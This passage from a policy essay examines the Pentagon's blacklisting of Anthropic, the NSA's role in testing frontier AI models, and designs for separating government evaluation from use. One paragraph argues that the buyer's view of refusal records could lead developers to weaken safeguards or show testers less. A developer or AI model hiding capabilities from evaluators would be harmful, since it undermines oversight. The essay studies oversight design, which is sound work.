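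The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

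### What a developer can refuse

Anthropic was free to refuse, but it told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

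In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) gives the opposing view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

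The government kept testing and using Anthropic's models throughout the dispute. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Military Times, 2026) reports that on 4 June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said companies including "even Anthropic" had agreed to let the government examine powerful models for 30 days. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos. So a company can refuse the Pentagon as a customer and still let it test its models, at least if the government badly wants one of them. A small developer with an ordinary model would have much less bargaining power.

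There is no public case of the government punishing a company for refusing a test. But Michael, who praised the 30-day examinations, also wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting Anthropic. At the same event, he spoke proudly of having "raced" to increase the use of AI, which he said had grown from about 80,000 monthly users to 1.5 million in six months. A developer's lawyers would find it hard to separate his requests as a tester from his powers as a buyer.

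The most worrying conflict is over refusals. A safety tester who asks a model for help with a dangerous virus wants it to refuse, while a military buyer may see the same refusal as a sign that the model will fail in an emergency. After the Washington ruling, a record of refusals can help justify excluding a company, even one with good intentions. If test reports reach the people who buy AI, developers have a reason to weaken safeguards or show the testers less.

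### Why users can make good testers

People who rely on a tool have strong reasons to find its faults. If an NSA analyst defends a military network with a model that misses an intruder, her own agency suffers. She will also use the model for months on real problems, while a tester may have only a few weeks with artificial ones. Someone who breaks into networks for a living can tell whether a model's attack would work against an alert defender, which Britain's published tests could not show.

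The NSA has also reported serious flaws when it could have kept them secret. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checks digital signatures, and publicly took credit. The agency's combination of attack and defence long predates AI. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm to a separate agency. The government left it in place, and the NSA later merged its offensive and defensive staff more closely.

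Using a model helps an agency test it more realistically, but the agency learns mostly about the faults that affect its own staff. An analyst would quickly notice if a model failed to find an intruder in a network, but would have no particular reason to notice that the same model helps a teenager with ransomware. An agency that attacks networks might count that ability as a strength.

### Ways to separate the roles

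Governments could divide the work in several ways.

| Design | Separation of testing from use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A security agency leads, as in the June 2026 order | Little, because the NSA's director also commands attacks | Outsiders cannot check his decisions |
| A separate testing team inside the agency | Moderate, if the team cannot pass on models or flaws | Both sides still answer to the same director |
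| A civilian lead, with security agencies contributing, as in the 2024 plan | Strong for unclassified tests | Secret tests still need the agencies' staff and computers |
| Assessors from outside research centres, as Mingyan Liu proposed | Strong, if they do not use the model themselves | The Pentagon pays for the centres |

Hickok argues that the White House should have set up a public civilian standard for evaluation, building on CAISI's existing agreements with developers. She also objects to an intelligence agency helping to decide which organisations get the strongest models early. CAISI was already the government's "main hub" for testing, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But in May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were arguing over who should do the work, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a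 role* (2026). The order settled the argument mostly in the spy agencies' favour.

CAISI's main problem is its small size. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told KEYT that it lacks the technical staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. It is also exposed to the government's disputes with suppliers, since the White House removed one of its directors for having worked at Anthropic.

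Putting a civilian agency in charge of testing also separates testing from use only if that agency controls who else can use the model. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute. If that means GCHQ staff could use the model themselves, the institute was giving a spy agency access as well as testing the model. GCHQ's hackers may only have been helping with the tests, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

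In a workable arrangement, the civilian centre would sign the agreement with the developer, hold the only copy of the model where possible, and record who uses it. NSA staff would write the secret tasks and mark the answers. For tests that have to run on the NSA's own computers, the agreement could allow the agency to use the model only for testing and require it to delete the model afterwards. An agency that wanted the model for its own work would have to negotiate a separate contract and could not use the test results to bargain.

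The agreement should also require the NSA to report any flaw it finds during a test to the manufacturer by a fixed date, unless the interagency board votes to keep the flaw secret. The NSA would lose some useful secrets, but fewer than it would have before other groups had similar models. Trump's order does not include limits on use in its list of protections for developers, though the unpublished framework may include some. If it does not, a developer can still ask for these terms before handing over a model, because the programme is voluntary.
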